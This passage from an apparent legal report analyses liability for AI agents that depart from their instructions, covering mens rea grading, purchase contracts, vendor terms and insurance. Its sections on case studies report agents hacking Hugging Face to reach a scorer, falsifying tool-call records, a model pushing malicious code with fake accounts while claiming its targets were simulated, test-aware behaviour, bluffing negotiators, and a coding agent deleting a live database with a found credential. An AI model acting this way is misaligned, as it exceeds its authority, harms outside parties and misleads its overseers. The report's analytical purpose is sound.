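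Their second experiment is closer to the question. Two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 unscripted sessions, and they regularly invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that appeared nowhere in their instructions. An agent that has been given no budget limit, but tells the other side it cannot go above a certain figure, has the correct information and asserts the opposite. That would support a finding that the agent knew its statement was false. The false statement need not be a departure from instructions, though, since plenty of users would be happy for their agent to bluff.

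Gervais and Nay use the results to judge the firm that releases an agent, which doesn't require grading the agent itself. A firm that has read such findings can hardly claim to be surprised when its agent exploits gaps in its controls to meet a target. Gervais and Nay argue that in fields such as finance and healthcare, releasing an agent without adequate safeguards may therefore be reckless, and declining to run available stress tests may support a finding of wilful blindness. This half of their argument is stronger because it concerns people's states of mind.

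### Stand-ins for intent, foresight and care

Mukherjee and Chang also want evidence about the agent to lead back to people. They call their method Operational Agency and describe it as a legal fiction that courts would use only to organise evidence after something has gone wrong. It replaces three questions that a court would ask about a human with three that it can ask about a system:

- How strongly did the system direct its behaviour towards a goal? This stands in for intent.
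- What did it predict would happen? This stands in for foresight.
- What safety architecture did it have? This stands in for the standard of care.

A second tool, a graph of the causal links between people, firms and AI systems, then divides the responsibility.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several smaller agents, the ScraperBots, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave a lawful, general instruction, the developer can say it made a general-purpose tool, and nobody can sue the bots. Under Operational Agency, a court might find strong goal-directedness if the ScraperBots concentrated on paywalled databases, and foresight if CreatorBot had labelled the material as protected before sending the ScraperBots to copy it. If there was no check on licences, the court would look for whoever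 could have added one but didn't. The graph might then point to the developer, or to a deployer that had switched the check off.

Mukherjee and Chang compare this with the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a master let a slave manage. Slaves were not legal persons. A master who had ordered a transaction owed the whole debt, but a master who had only provided the fund generally owed no more than the fund contained. So Roman courts based the extent of a master's liability on what he had authorised, without deciding whether the slave deserved blame.

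Of the three stand-ins, predictive processing is the most useful for grading departures, because knowledge and recklessness both depend on what an agent had represented about the rule and the risk. Goal-directedness separates purposeful behaviour from noise but not disobedience from obedience, because an obedient agent is just as goal-directed. Safety architecture is a fact about the firm, so it is valuable for deciding who pays but doesn't help decide whether the agent misread its instructions.

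### A definition of intention that a computer can check

Researchers have also tried to define intention precisely enough to test. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, start from the idea that an agent intends an outcome if the outcome is part of its reason for acting. Take away the need to act in order to get that outcome, and the agent would have been just as well off doing something else. In simplified form, an agent that chose act *a* intended outcome *O* if there was an alternative *a′* for which

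value(*a′*, with *O* guaranteed) ≥ value(*a*)

although *a′* was worse than *a* without the guarantee. "Value" here means how well the agent expects to do by its own objective. The full definition also excludes outcomes that add nothing to the guarantee.

In the flooded flat example, suppose the agent scores one point for each dollar it saves, and turning off the heating saves $40. Turning it off is worth 40 points and leaving it on is worth 0. If someone guaranteed the $40 saving even with the heating on, leaving it on would be worth as much as turning it off, so the agent intended the saving. If someone instead guaranteed that the pipes would burst, leaving the heating on would still be worth 0, so the agent did not intend the flood.

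In the version where the agent is campaigning against a tenant, suppose it scores 40 points for flooding the flat. If the pipe were certain to burst either way, leaving the heating on would be worth 40 points, so this time the agent intended the flood.

The definition covers purpose, including the choice of a means to an end, but not knowledge. Under it, an energy-saving agent that put the chance of a burst at 99% would still not intend the burst, whereas the Model Penal Code would treat a person in that position as acting knowingly. A grading rule would therefore need a separate measure of what the agent predicted.

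Nobody can look up a language model's scoring of outcomes either, so Ward and colleagues infer intention from behaviour. An investigator can recreate the freezing night with the savings target already met. If the agent now leaves the heating on, it probably turned the heating off the first time to save money. The test requires access to the same model and a convincing copy of the situation, and investigators have had trouble with both in real cases.

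### What OpenAI's agents were after

The Hugging Face intrusion is the best-documented case for testing the grades. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three researchers, two from the evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research, found during six days at OpenAI's offices. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted to one another. OpenAI did not pay them, but it gave them free use of its models and could redact non-public information.

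OpenAI had told the agents to solve hacking exercises, each by exploiting a particular flaw. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents that received them looked for a way to cheat. They soon worked out the answers, but believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI ran no such check, so the answers alone would have passed. About 1,200 agents shared ideas on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

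METR had AI tools classify the reasons recorded by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, and an agent could have several. Information about the scorer or access to it interested 97 agents, finding solutions or other agents' transcripts interested 89, and helping their peers interested 21. METR's count had no category for a wish to harm Hugging Face. The investigators had no time to check the classifications carefully, but the scorer would remain the main reason even if a fair number were wrong.

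The agents also recorded that the attack was outside their task. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." In samples of 10 to 30 transcripts, METR found frequent such statements and no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the exercise.

A few agents held back. One refused to take part because the activity was malicious. Another kept using stolen credentials but decided not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. A third vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to data, and the agent that proposed it complied. These exceptions matter for grading because they show that the distinction between permitted and forbidden acts could change what an agent did. Across all the transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which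 an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

An agent whose transcript contains such an admission departed from its instructions knowingly. The break-in at Hugging Face was also intentional, as Ward and colleagues define the term, because it was chosen as a way to get information about the scorer. Damage to Hugging Face was at most a side effect. An agent that noticed a serious danger to the company's systems and carried on would be reckless about that danger, while the one that avoided restarting machines was more careful than that. No single grade fits all 700 agents, and a court that wanted one for the whole incident would do best to concentrate on the agents that took the decisive steps.

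### A model that kept attacking

The second case is harder to grade. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Its usual cyber safeguards were off, and it had deliberately been given internet access. In 9 of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people or organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

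The model's reasoning often included the claim that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation, an excuse the OpenAI agents had not relied on. If that belief was an honest and reasonable mistake, it would rule out knowledge. AISI's technical report on the incident, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, says it is "uncertain to what extent the model recognised" that its targets were real.

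AISI's researchers then recreated the situation in simulation (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). They found that the model again frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, and that its justifications were invalid. It attacked no less often when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Yet when they asked it separately about the same situations, it often answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar but less prominent results in models from other companies.

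These replays resemble the test for intention. If the model had attacked because it believed nobody was real, removing that belief should have reduced the attacks. The rate stayed the same, so the belief looks more like a justification that accompanied the attacks than their cause. Alternatively, the model may have disbelieved the warning, and correctly, since the replays were simulations. Its separate answers show that it could identify the harm when asked, but not that it did so while working on the task.

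Recklessness is probably the best fit for the original incident. The model had good evidence that it might be dealing with real people, considered that possibility in its reasoning, and went ahead on the basis of a bad argument. An answer it gave later in a different conversation is not enough to show that it knew they were real.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) also uses the word "recklessness", which it describes as "a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task". It covers the three test intrusions that Anthropic disclosed in July and a fourth found in August. Criminal lawyers would also require awareness of the risk. In these four cases the prompts had wrongly told the models that they had no internet access, so a fair grade would start below recklessness and rise only as the model came across evidence that the prompt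 was wrong. In the case that most concerned Anthropic, Mythos 5 came across clear evidence of this but kept repeating that it was in a simulation while it uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

### Can a court trust the written reasoning?

Both gradings depend heavily on what the agents wrote, which may not reflect what caused the act. The invalid justifications in AISI's replays are an example, and Järviniemi and colleagues warn that these justifications could make monitoring harder.

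A court can reduce the problem by giving different weight to admissions and excuses. If the log contains an admission such as "the user only authorises the target server" just before the agent attacks another server, the agent had the relevant information when it acted, whatever else influenced the act, and a knowing departure requires little more. An excuse such as "these people are simulated" helps only if it was sincere and reasonable, and a court can check it against the evidence available to the model. A court would treat a human defendant's diary in much the same way.

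An agent's admissions in its reasoning are also more credible than an explanation requested afterwards if the agent was not writing for an audience. METR found that OpenAI's agents worked hard to disguise their actions from the scorer but made little effort to disguise their reasoning, apparently because they did not expect the scorer to read it. OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on the content of their reasoning, which may also help explain why the agents did so little to disguise it.

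The record of an agent's actions may be less reliable than lawyers would assume. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, METR found clear evidence that agents had falsified what a tool call appeared to do. The examples were small tests, but more extensive falsification would have been harder to spot. The investigators also used AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of their reading. A grade that could cost a firm millions of dollars should be based on logs stored where the agent cannot alter them, and on passages that a human has read.

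Relying on written reasoning could also encourage developers to train models to write fewer damning sentences, because that would be the cheapest way to limit damages. A grading rule should therefore let conduct prove knowledge without any admission. When an agent hits a block labelled "manager's approval required", finds a way past it and omits this from its report, that sequence is good evidence of knowledge by itself. Rhode Island's bill would have had juries draw a similar inference.

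### Agents that suspect a test

Replays have a weakness too, because a model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI found that newer Claude models attacked less often than Mythos 5, but also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the newer models attacked less because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

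The difference could be large. Suppose a model writes that it suspects a test in 60 of 100 replays, and it attacks in 6 of those 60 and in 12 of the other 40. Its overall rate is 18%, but the 30% rate in the other 40 might be a better estimate for ordinary use, where the model would have less reason for suspicion. Even that estimate assumes the model mentions every suspicion it has.

This is a serious problem for predicting what a model will do next, but a smaller one for grading what it has already done. The original log is the main evidence of whether the bakery's agent restated the rule and broke it, and replays can support or weaken that finding. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A court could reach a similar result by treating "I thought it was a test" like any other mistake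 of fact, which would excuse the agent only if it had decent grounds for the belief.

### A grade without anyone to blame

The most fundamental objection is that mens rea exists to measure blame, and blame makes no sense without someone to blame. If an agent cannot deserve punishment, it might seem a category mistake to find that it acted "knowingly".

Gervais and Nay's comparison with animals is a good reply. The law makes the keeper of a dog with known dangerous tendencies strictly liable for what it does, and no court has to decide whether the dog felt malice. The dog's record matters because the keeper can learn from it. Grading an agent's departures can be useful for the same reason. Clearer instructions or a more capable model would probably help with a misreading, but they might not help with a knowing departure, because the agent had already understood the rule and a more capable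 agent may be better at getting around the next one.

So the objection defeats the case for punishing the agent, but not the case for grading its departures by state of mind. It is also a reason to avoid criminal vocabulary in front of a jury. Jurors who hear that an agent acted with a "guilty mind" might feel they have found the culprit and go easier on the firm that released it. Telling them instead that "the agent had recorded that this was forbidden" conveys the same finding without that risk.

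### What the grade could decide

Punitive damages are the most tempting use of these grades and the easiest to get wrong. It would be fairer to treat an agent's knowing departure as notice to its developer than as the developer's malice. If it automatically counted as malice, a careful firm could be punished for one bizarre act in ten million tasks. After the first confirmed knowing departure, the developer knows that its model can behave this way. If the developer then receives 40 similar reports and changes nothing, a jury can punish it for its own recklessness, and the agents' grades are part of the proof.

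Insurers and their customers could use the grade in an exclusion, but they would need to specify whose state of mind counts. Liability policies commonly exclude harm the policyholder expected or intended. If a purchasing agent's knowledge counted as the bakery's, the bakery could lose cover for a purchase it had expressly forbidden.

The grade may be most useful for deciding when a firm must withdraw a model. A negligent departure might call for a software fix, and a reckless one for a compulsory confirmation step. A knowing departure that investigators can reproduce would justify suspending the model from that kind of work until the developer can show the behaviour has stopped. The firm would also have to keep a working copy of the model for investigators to test. METR could not run the main internal model involved in the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI told the investigators that its own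 researchers could not use it either, so nobody could test whether those agents would have attacked if they had already known how the scorer worked.

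## What can a purchase contract settle in advance?

A bakery chain that buys an AI purchasing agent can agree with the vendor in advance on who pays if the agent departs from its instructions. The vendor may be a deployer or a developer selling its own service. Courts generally enforce such agreements between businesses, even if they would have divided the loss differently themselves. An agreement is especially useful while there is so little case law. *Rogue AI Agents Won’t Be Testifying—You Will*, a guide from the law firm Venable, notes that US courts have not yet ruled definitively on whether a company is liable for what its agent does outside the limits the company set.

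Blycha and colleagues point out that the protocols agents use to identify themselves and connect to tools can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the act.

A contract binds only the people who agree to it, so the buyer and vendor cannot take away an outsider's claim. In the case of the flooded flat, the management company and its vendor could only have decided which of them would ultimately bear the cost of the downstairs neighbour's claim, usually through an indemnity, a promise to bear another party's specified losses. If the management company owed the neighbour $75,000 and the vendor had promised to indemnify it, the company would pay her and collect $75,000 from the vendor. If the vendor had gone bankrupt, the company would still owe her the money. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly prevents manufacturers from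 using a contract to limit or exclude their liability to an injured person.

### Terms worth negotiating

The buyer should first specify what the agent may do, with whom and for how much. "Order ingredients from the suppliers on this list, up to $20,000 an order and $60,000 a month" leaves much less to argue about than "Assist with procurement", which is nearly useless. The monthly limit matters because an agent that cannot place one $100,000 order might place five for $20,000 each. The software should enforce the same limits, as Venable recommends. If the contract allows $20,000 but the agent's payment card allows $500,000, the buyer may have an excellent claim, but only after the money is lost. These limits also may not protect the buyer against a supplier who did not know about them.

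Some acts should need a person's approval whatever they cost, such as deleting records, publishing something or paying a new supplier in advance. The contract should name who can approve them and treat silence as a refusal, since agents often work while those people are asleep. An approval should count only if the request included the price and the other main terms.

A warranty is a contractual promise that something is or will be true. If it turns out to be false, the buyer can normally recover damages without proving that the vendor was careless. The most useful warranty here is that the agent will act within the reasonable meaning of its instructions. A vendor can promise this even though it can't be sure the agent will always comply, just as a cannery can promise that every tin is sound while knowing that a few will not be. In both cases, the seller is agreeing to pay for the failures.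 If one customer in 1,000 lost $100,000 to a departure each year, the warranty would cost the vendor an average of $100 per customer per year, which it could add to the price.

Contracts usually also cap what the vendor can owe, often at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. The exceptions to the cap can matter more than its size. Contracts commonly lift the cap for a party's "wilful misconduct", but an agent's knowing departure from its instructions is probably not wilful misconduct by the vendor if nobody at the vendor chose it. A buyer who wants the cap to lift for knowing departures should say so in the contract. Vendors also commonly exclude indirect losses such as lost profits, so the contract should state that the buyer can recover money the agent wrongly pays to other people.

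These promises are hard to enforce without evidence. The vendor should keep the interaction log where the agent cannot alter it, give the buyer a copy, and retain it for as long as the buyer can sue, generally four years for a written contract in California. The vendor should also report any departure within a fixed time of discovering it, ideally including departures by other customers' agents that have the same cause. If the vendor loses the log, it should have to prove that the agent stayed within its instructions. This term is a contractual version of the adverse inference that Yao would let courts draw, but it does not depend on a judge's discretion.

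### What the vendors' own terms provide

Section 14 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, covers its personal agents, called Dots, and related features. Users are responsible for "actions [the agents] take and content they share on your behalf", and for any transactions. Users must also set clear instructions and appropriate limits, and review what the agent does. If a purchase goes wrong, they must promptly raise the error with their bank or payment provider.

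Section 14 does not distinguish between an agent that follows its instructions and one that departs from them. If Heyneman had used a Dot, he could have argued that a sponsorship he had ruled out was not made "on your behalf". OpenAI could have replied that the agent bought it while doing his task. Courts often interpret an ambiguous standard term against the company that wrote it, so Heyneman would have had some chance, but his argument would have depended on a phrase that does not address departures from instructions.

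Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have no separate rule for agents. They make the business customer responsible for "all activity under its account" and for deciding where a person should review the model's outputs. xAI's enterprise terms use narrower wording, making the customer responsible for actions taken by the customer or its permitted users. It is unclear whether that includes something an agent did against the user's wishes.

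The warranties cover little. Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and disclaims any promise that they will be accurate or fit for a particular purpose. In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI warranted that its services would materially conform to their documentation. That warranty could help a customer whose agent made a purchase without asking if the documentation promised that the agent would always ask first, but not if it merely advised customers to supervise their agents.

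Both companies offer indemnities, but mainly against claims that the service or its output infringes intellectual property. Microsoft and Google have also offered business customers copyright indemnities for their main AI products since 2023. These would help a customer sued over a copied photograph, but not one whose agent had flooded a flat or bought the wrong flour. A customer may also have to indemnify the provider. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in online terms, quotes a Google term that requires business users to defend and indemnify Google against certain claims.

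OpenAI's 2025 agreement similarly required customers to indemnify it against outsiders' claims related to the customers' own applications, and the liability cap did not apply to this indemnity. Suppose the deployer in the flood example had built its heating agent on an OpenAI model under those terms. The jury made the deployer pay $45,000 and the developer, in this case OpenAI, $30,000. OpenAI could have asked the deployer to reimburse its $30,000, raising the deployer's total to $75,000. It might not have succeeded, because courts are often reluctant to read a general indemnity as covering the protected party's own negligence. Anthropic's terms require customers to indemnify it against claims related to their inputs or to certain prohibited uses. That looks narrower, but inputs include the instructions a customer gives an agent.

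Anthropic caps its liability, including for negligence and strict product liability, at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. The only exception is for indemnities. It also excludes indirect losses, including lost data, so a customer whose agent wiped a database might recover nothing. OpenAI's 2025 agreement had the same 12-month cap but lifted it for gross negligence and wilful misconduct as well as indemnities. OpenAI has since replaced that agreement, and ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary, indicates that the 12-month limit remains.

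The law restricts these caps somewhat. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with American customers, and in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw* (2025) the state's highest court held that a contract cannot limit damages for wilful injury. But this rule again concerns the vendor's own state of mind, so an agent's knowing departure from its instructions probably would not remove the cap by itself.

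Beta services offer even less protection. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cap its liability for them at the lesser of $1,000 and 12 months' fees, and provide no indemnity. OpenAI's 2025 agreement excluded all liability for beta services. A buyer should therefore check whether the feature that lets an agent spend money is still officially in beta.

### What public buyers have obtained

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other federal agencies use, has written its own AI clause. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, the clause took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers agentic systems that handle government data, and it overrides any conflicting terms of service, including terms an official accepted by clicking a button.

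The first draft, published in March as GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required agents to summarise their intermediate steps and decisions. The contractor would have had to report security incidents within 72 hours and preserve the relevant logs for at least 90 days. These duties would have helped an agency investigate some departures, such as an agent wiping a mail server, which would have been a security incident. But an agent paying twice the going rate for office chairs probably would not have counted as one, and nothing in the draft guaranteed that its log would survive until somebody noticed the price.

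GSA also changed its position on who in the supply chain should carry these duties. The March draft made the contractor responsible for its AI provider's compliance. Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that a June revision divided the duties among the model's developer, the operator that hosts it, the integrator that configures it and the company that delivers the finished service. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association that had also commented on the first draft (PSC, 2026), says it told GSA that passing these obligations on to developers of open-weight models was unworkable. GSA dropped the four roles from the final clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the main contractor remains responsible for carrying out the clause, and that the only subcontractors it must pass its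 duties on to are those that handle government data.

This is simpler for an agency, because it can hold one company to account without first working out which of four caused the problem. It is riskier for the contractor, which must try to get matching promises from its own suppliers.

Will reports that the final clause lets agencies suspend a model at any time and run their own automated tests on it. Contractors have seven days to disclose a material change that weakens a model's safeguards or degrades its performance. If an agency ends an order because the contractor broke the rules, the contractor may owe the cost of taking the system out of service, up to 25% of the order's value. This payment does not cover harm the agent caused while it was running.

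The March draft had no rule on who bears the loss when an agent departs from its instructions, and neither Will nor Wiley's summary mentions one in the final version. An agency whose agent ordered the wrong equipment would have to rely on the rest of its contract and on general procurement law.

The European Union has model clauses, last updated in March 2025, that public buyers can attach to a contract for AI. They require risk management, automatic logging and human oversight, in line with the EU's AI Act. They leave liability to the main contract, so a city that attaches them still has to negotiate who pays when an agent departs from its instructions.

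### A sample clause and a $100,000 loss

A short clause could fill this gap. The following is an illustration, not a finished legal document:

1. The agent may act only within the reasonable meaning of the buyer's instructions and the limits in the attached schedule.
2. The vendor will reimburse the buyer's loss, including money paid to others, if the agent breaches clause 1 or carries out an instruction without reasonable skill. The buyer bears the loss if the agent followed a reasonable reading of an ambiguous instruction, or to the extent that the buyer caused the loss by disabling a safeguard.
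3. The vendor's liability may not exceed the fees paid in the 12 months before the loss. This cap does not apply if the agent represented the act as forbidden or unwanted and did it anyway.
4. The vendor will keep complete logs for four years, give the buyer a copy on request, and report any breach of clause 1 within 72 hours of discovering it. If the vendor cannot produce the logs, it must prove that the agent complied with clauses 1 and 2, or that the cap applies.

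Suppose the bakery chain pays $2,000 a month for its agent, so 12 months' fees are $24,000. The chain has left the schedule of limits blank. In October a manager asks the agent to get enough flour in for the winter, and it orders 250 tonnes at $500 a tonne. The chain can store and use only 50 tonnes. The supplier refuses to take back the other 200, and that flour, worth $100,000, spoils.

The log could support a finding of an ambiguous instruction, a capability failure or a knowing departure. The instruction was ambiguous if the manager meant the December rush and the agent, which had no information about storage, reasonably took "winter" to last until March. The error was a capability failure if the agent correctly decided on 50 tonnes and then misread the supplier's units. The agent knowingly departed from its instructions if the manager had added "no more than 50 tonnes" and the agent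 restated that limit before exceeding it to get a bulk discount.

| Finding | Vendor pays | Chain bears | Vendor would pay if the cap had no exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous instruction | $0 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Capability failure | $24,000 | $76,000 | $24,000 |
| Knowing departure | $100,000 | $0 | $24,000 |

If the agent departed from its instructions unknowingly, the result would be the same as for the capability failure. Under a typical vendor's standard contract, the chain would recover at most $24,000 on any of the three findings. It might recover nothing, because the vendor would have promised nothing about the agent's conduct and would call the spoiled flour an indirect loss.

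Filling in the schedule would have changed the first result. If orders above $20,000 had needed approval, the agent would have breached clause 1 however it interpreted "winter", and the vendor would have owed $24,000. More usefully, an agent that followed the limit would have requested approval before ordering, and the manager would have noticed the 250 tonnes.

The difference between the second and third findings is $76,000, so the parties will fight over the log. Without clause 4, a vendor that lost the log might pay nothing, because the chain could not prove what had happened. The clause could make that vendor pay the full $100,000.

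The chain also needs to be careful about what it does with the flour. Venable explains that a principal who knows the facts and accepts the benefits of an unauthorised act can end up ratifying it, so the law treats it as authorised from the start. If the chain sells some of the surplus to reduce its loss, it should first tell the vendor in writing that it does not approve the order.

Vendors have a good reason to resist the exception in clause 3. A fault in a new model could affect 10,000 customers on the same day, and if each lost $100,000, the vendor would owe $1 billion. One compromise is a higher cap for knowing departures, such as three years' fees. The vendor would then pay $72,000 for the flour and the chain would bear the remaining $28,000.

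A liability cap tied to the agent's spending limit would make more sense than one tied to the vendor's fees, because an agent with low fees can still place very large orders. If the cap equaled the agent's monthly spending limit, a vendor worried about its exposure could set a low limit by default and charge customers more to raise it.

### Who can get terms like these?

Heyneman's company was too small to negotiate any of this. A small buyer accepts the vendor's standard terms by clicking a button or starting to use the service, and Anthropic can change its business terms on 30 days' notice. Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's 2025 agreement send disputes to arbitration, which is usually private. Many disputes about agents may therefore produce no public decision, and courts will take longer to settle the legal questions that make these contracts necessary.

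Larger private buyers may do better. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, suggests that they borrow the structure of GSA's clause without assuming that they have GSA's bargaining power. The buyer would get notice that a model is changing, access to its successor and a chance to test it. GSA's March draft would have required reasonable efforts to provide 30 days of access before a major model change. Testing matters for departures because a new model may interpret the same instructions differently. The chain could give the new model last winter's instructions and check how much flour it tries to order.

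Vendors answer that they cannot promise how an agent will behave when they neither see nor control how the buyer sets it up. They are partly right, since the buyer chooses which accounts the agent can use, how much it can spend and whether anyone checks its work. Anthropic also states in its terms that, when customers use its models through Amazon's or Google's cloud service, its technology generally gives it no access to what they type or what the model replies. But the same terms make an exception for models that Anthropic designates as "Covered Models", whose inputs and outputs it may retain and review for safety, even on the cloud services.

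The vendors' own copyright indemnities also show a way around the problem. OpenAI indemnifies business customers against copyright claims even though it does not control how they use its models' output, but it withholds the indemnity if the customer disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A vendor could similarly cover an agent's departures from its instructions, for example by promising to pay unless the customer had switched off the confirmation step. GSA's final clause takes a related approach by requiring the contractor to supply guidance, documentation and the technical means for compliance where it depends on how an agency configures a model.

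The argument about control is also much weaker when the agent knowingly departs from its instructions. If the buyer wrote "no more than 50 tonnes" and the agent repeated the limit before breaking it, the more likely causes are the model's training or the deployer's software, and the vendor has more influence over both than the buyer does.

A deployer that accepts this argument may be unable to recover what it pays out. Suppose it gives the bakery chain the sample clause and pays $100,000 for a knowing departure caused by the underlying model. If it pays the model's developer $600,000 a year, a liability cap of 12 months' fees is more than enough to cover the loss. But the developer has promised nothing about how the model will treat instructions, so the deployer may have no claim. Deployers are unlikely to offer good terms widely until developers offer similar terms to them.

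In the meantime, a small buyer can protect itself without the vendor's agreement by limiting what the agent can access. If the chain's suppliers insisted on payment in advance and its agent had only a prepaid card with $5,000 on it, the agent could have wasted at most $5,000 on flour.

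## How do insurers exclude, cover and price departures?

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses to manage bookings, payments and vehicle records, in nine seconds. Crane gives the founder's account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a test copy of the system when a login problem stopped it, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for a credential and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the credential to manage web addresses, but the credential also let the agent delete the volume, which held both the live database and its backups.

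The next morning, the rental businesses had no record of the people arriving to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered everything (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. The rule it later cited in admitting fault prohibited only destructive commands in git, a program that manages versions of code, but no sensible reader would infer that deleting a database was fine. The deletion was a departure, though perhaps not a knowing one with regard to the live data, since the agent wrote afterwards that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test system.

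### Which policy would pay?

PocketOS faced its own losses, mostly emergency work and lost income, and whatever it might owe the rental businesses.

A company seeking cover for its own losses would naturally look to its cyber policy. Such a policy typically pays for restoring data and for income lost during an outage, but only if a specified event, called the trigger, has occurred. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters story, explains that most cyber policies are written for a specific security event, such as an employee stealing data or an attack on a server. An agent can cause a loss without such an event, especially if it uses access that the company gave it.

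PocketOS could argue that the agent's use of the credential was unauthorised, because nobody had provided the credential for that job. The insurer could answer that PocketOS left the credential where its own agent could read it, and that Railway's system correctly accepted it. Some cyber policies also cover accidental system failures that involve no attacker, which would suit PocketOS better. Such cover usually starts after a waiting period of several hours, and this disruption lasted more than a day.

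To cover claims by the rental businesses, PocketOS would need technology errors and omissions insurance (tech E&O), a form of professional liability insurance for companies that sell technology. It pays when a customer is harmed because the company's product or service failed. PocketOS's own carelessness, for example in storing such a powerful credential, would not be a reason to refuse payment, because the policy is meant to cover carelessness.

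General liability insurance would probably pay nothing, because it mainly covers injury to people and damage to tangible property, and the standard American form does not treat electronic data as tangible property. But it would be the main policy in the case of the flooded flat.

Cursor and Railway may have their own liability insurance, but it would pay only if they were legally liable to PocketOS, and their contracts might leave little to claim. An insurer that paid PocketOS could usually take over its claims against them, a right called subrogation. The insurer would then face a dispute over whether Railway offered credentials with limited powers. Crane writes that every Railway credential had full powers. Abdelwahab replies in Railway's account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower ones existed, but concedes that the process for creating one did not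 make the choice obvious.

The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes a further complication it calls classification risk. Cover generally depends on the legal claim brought, not on the technology involved. If a rental business sued PocketOS for a failed service, the claim would fall under tech E&O. If the same incident led investors to sue its directors for exaggerating how safe its systems were, that claim would fall under directors' and officers' insurance.

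### From silence to exclusion

Until recently most policies did not mention AI, so they covered losses involving AI on the same terms as any others. Insurers call this "silent" cover. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares it with "silent cyber" twenty years ago, when insurers found that they were paying for hacking losses under ordinary policies without having priced that risk. Insurers responded by adding exclusions, which remove a type of loss from cover, and selling separate cyber policies.

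The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which is part of the data company Verisk and drafts the standard forms that most American general liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Each removes a different part of the cover, as Verisk explained to Insurance Journal (2026):

| Form | What it removes when the harm arises out of generative AI | A claim it could affect |
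|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury | The neighbour's claim against the management company whose agent turned off the heating |
| CG 40 48 | Personal and advertising injury only, a category that includes defamation | The software maintainer's claim over an agent's blog post |
| CG 35 08 | Bodily injury and property damage under cover for products and completed work | The neighbour's claim against the deployer that sold the heating agent |

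The law firm Cohen Seglias' *New Generative AI Insurance Exclusion* quotes the definition of generative AI in CG 40 47. The definition covers a machine-learning system trained on data "with the ability to create content or responses", including text and code. An agent built on a language model has that ability, so it is very likely covered even if the harmful output was a command to a thermostat.

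The words "arising out of" matter just as much, because American courts often read them as requiring only a loose causal connection. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a builder who uses AI for one estimate and does the rest of the job conventionally. The exclusion could apply to any later claim that the estimate contributes to. The builder would have some arguments against this, since courts also read exclusions narrowly and generally make the insurer prove that one applies.

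W. R. Berkley, a large commercial insurer, went further in 2025 with an "absolute" AI exclusion for directors' and officers' insurance, professional liability insurance and fiduciary liability insurance, which protects people who manage employee benefit plans. According to Insurance Journal, it excludes claims over the use or development of AI, and even claims that the policyholder failed to notice somebody else's AI-generated content. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to Lloyd's underwriters, sets out a similar clause. It applies to AI used "by any person or entity" and lists promises made by a chatbot, so it would have excluded the passenger's claim in *Moffatt*. If PocketOS's professional liability policy contained such a clause, the insurer would probably refuse to pay the rental businesses. A narrower version applies only to generative AI used by the insured, but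 *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) criticises it as still extremely broad.

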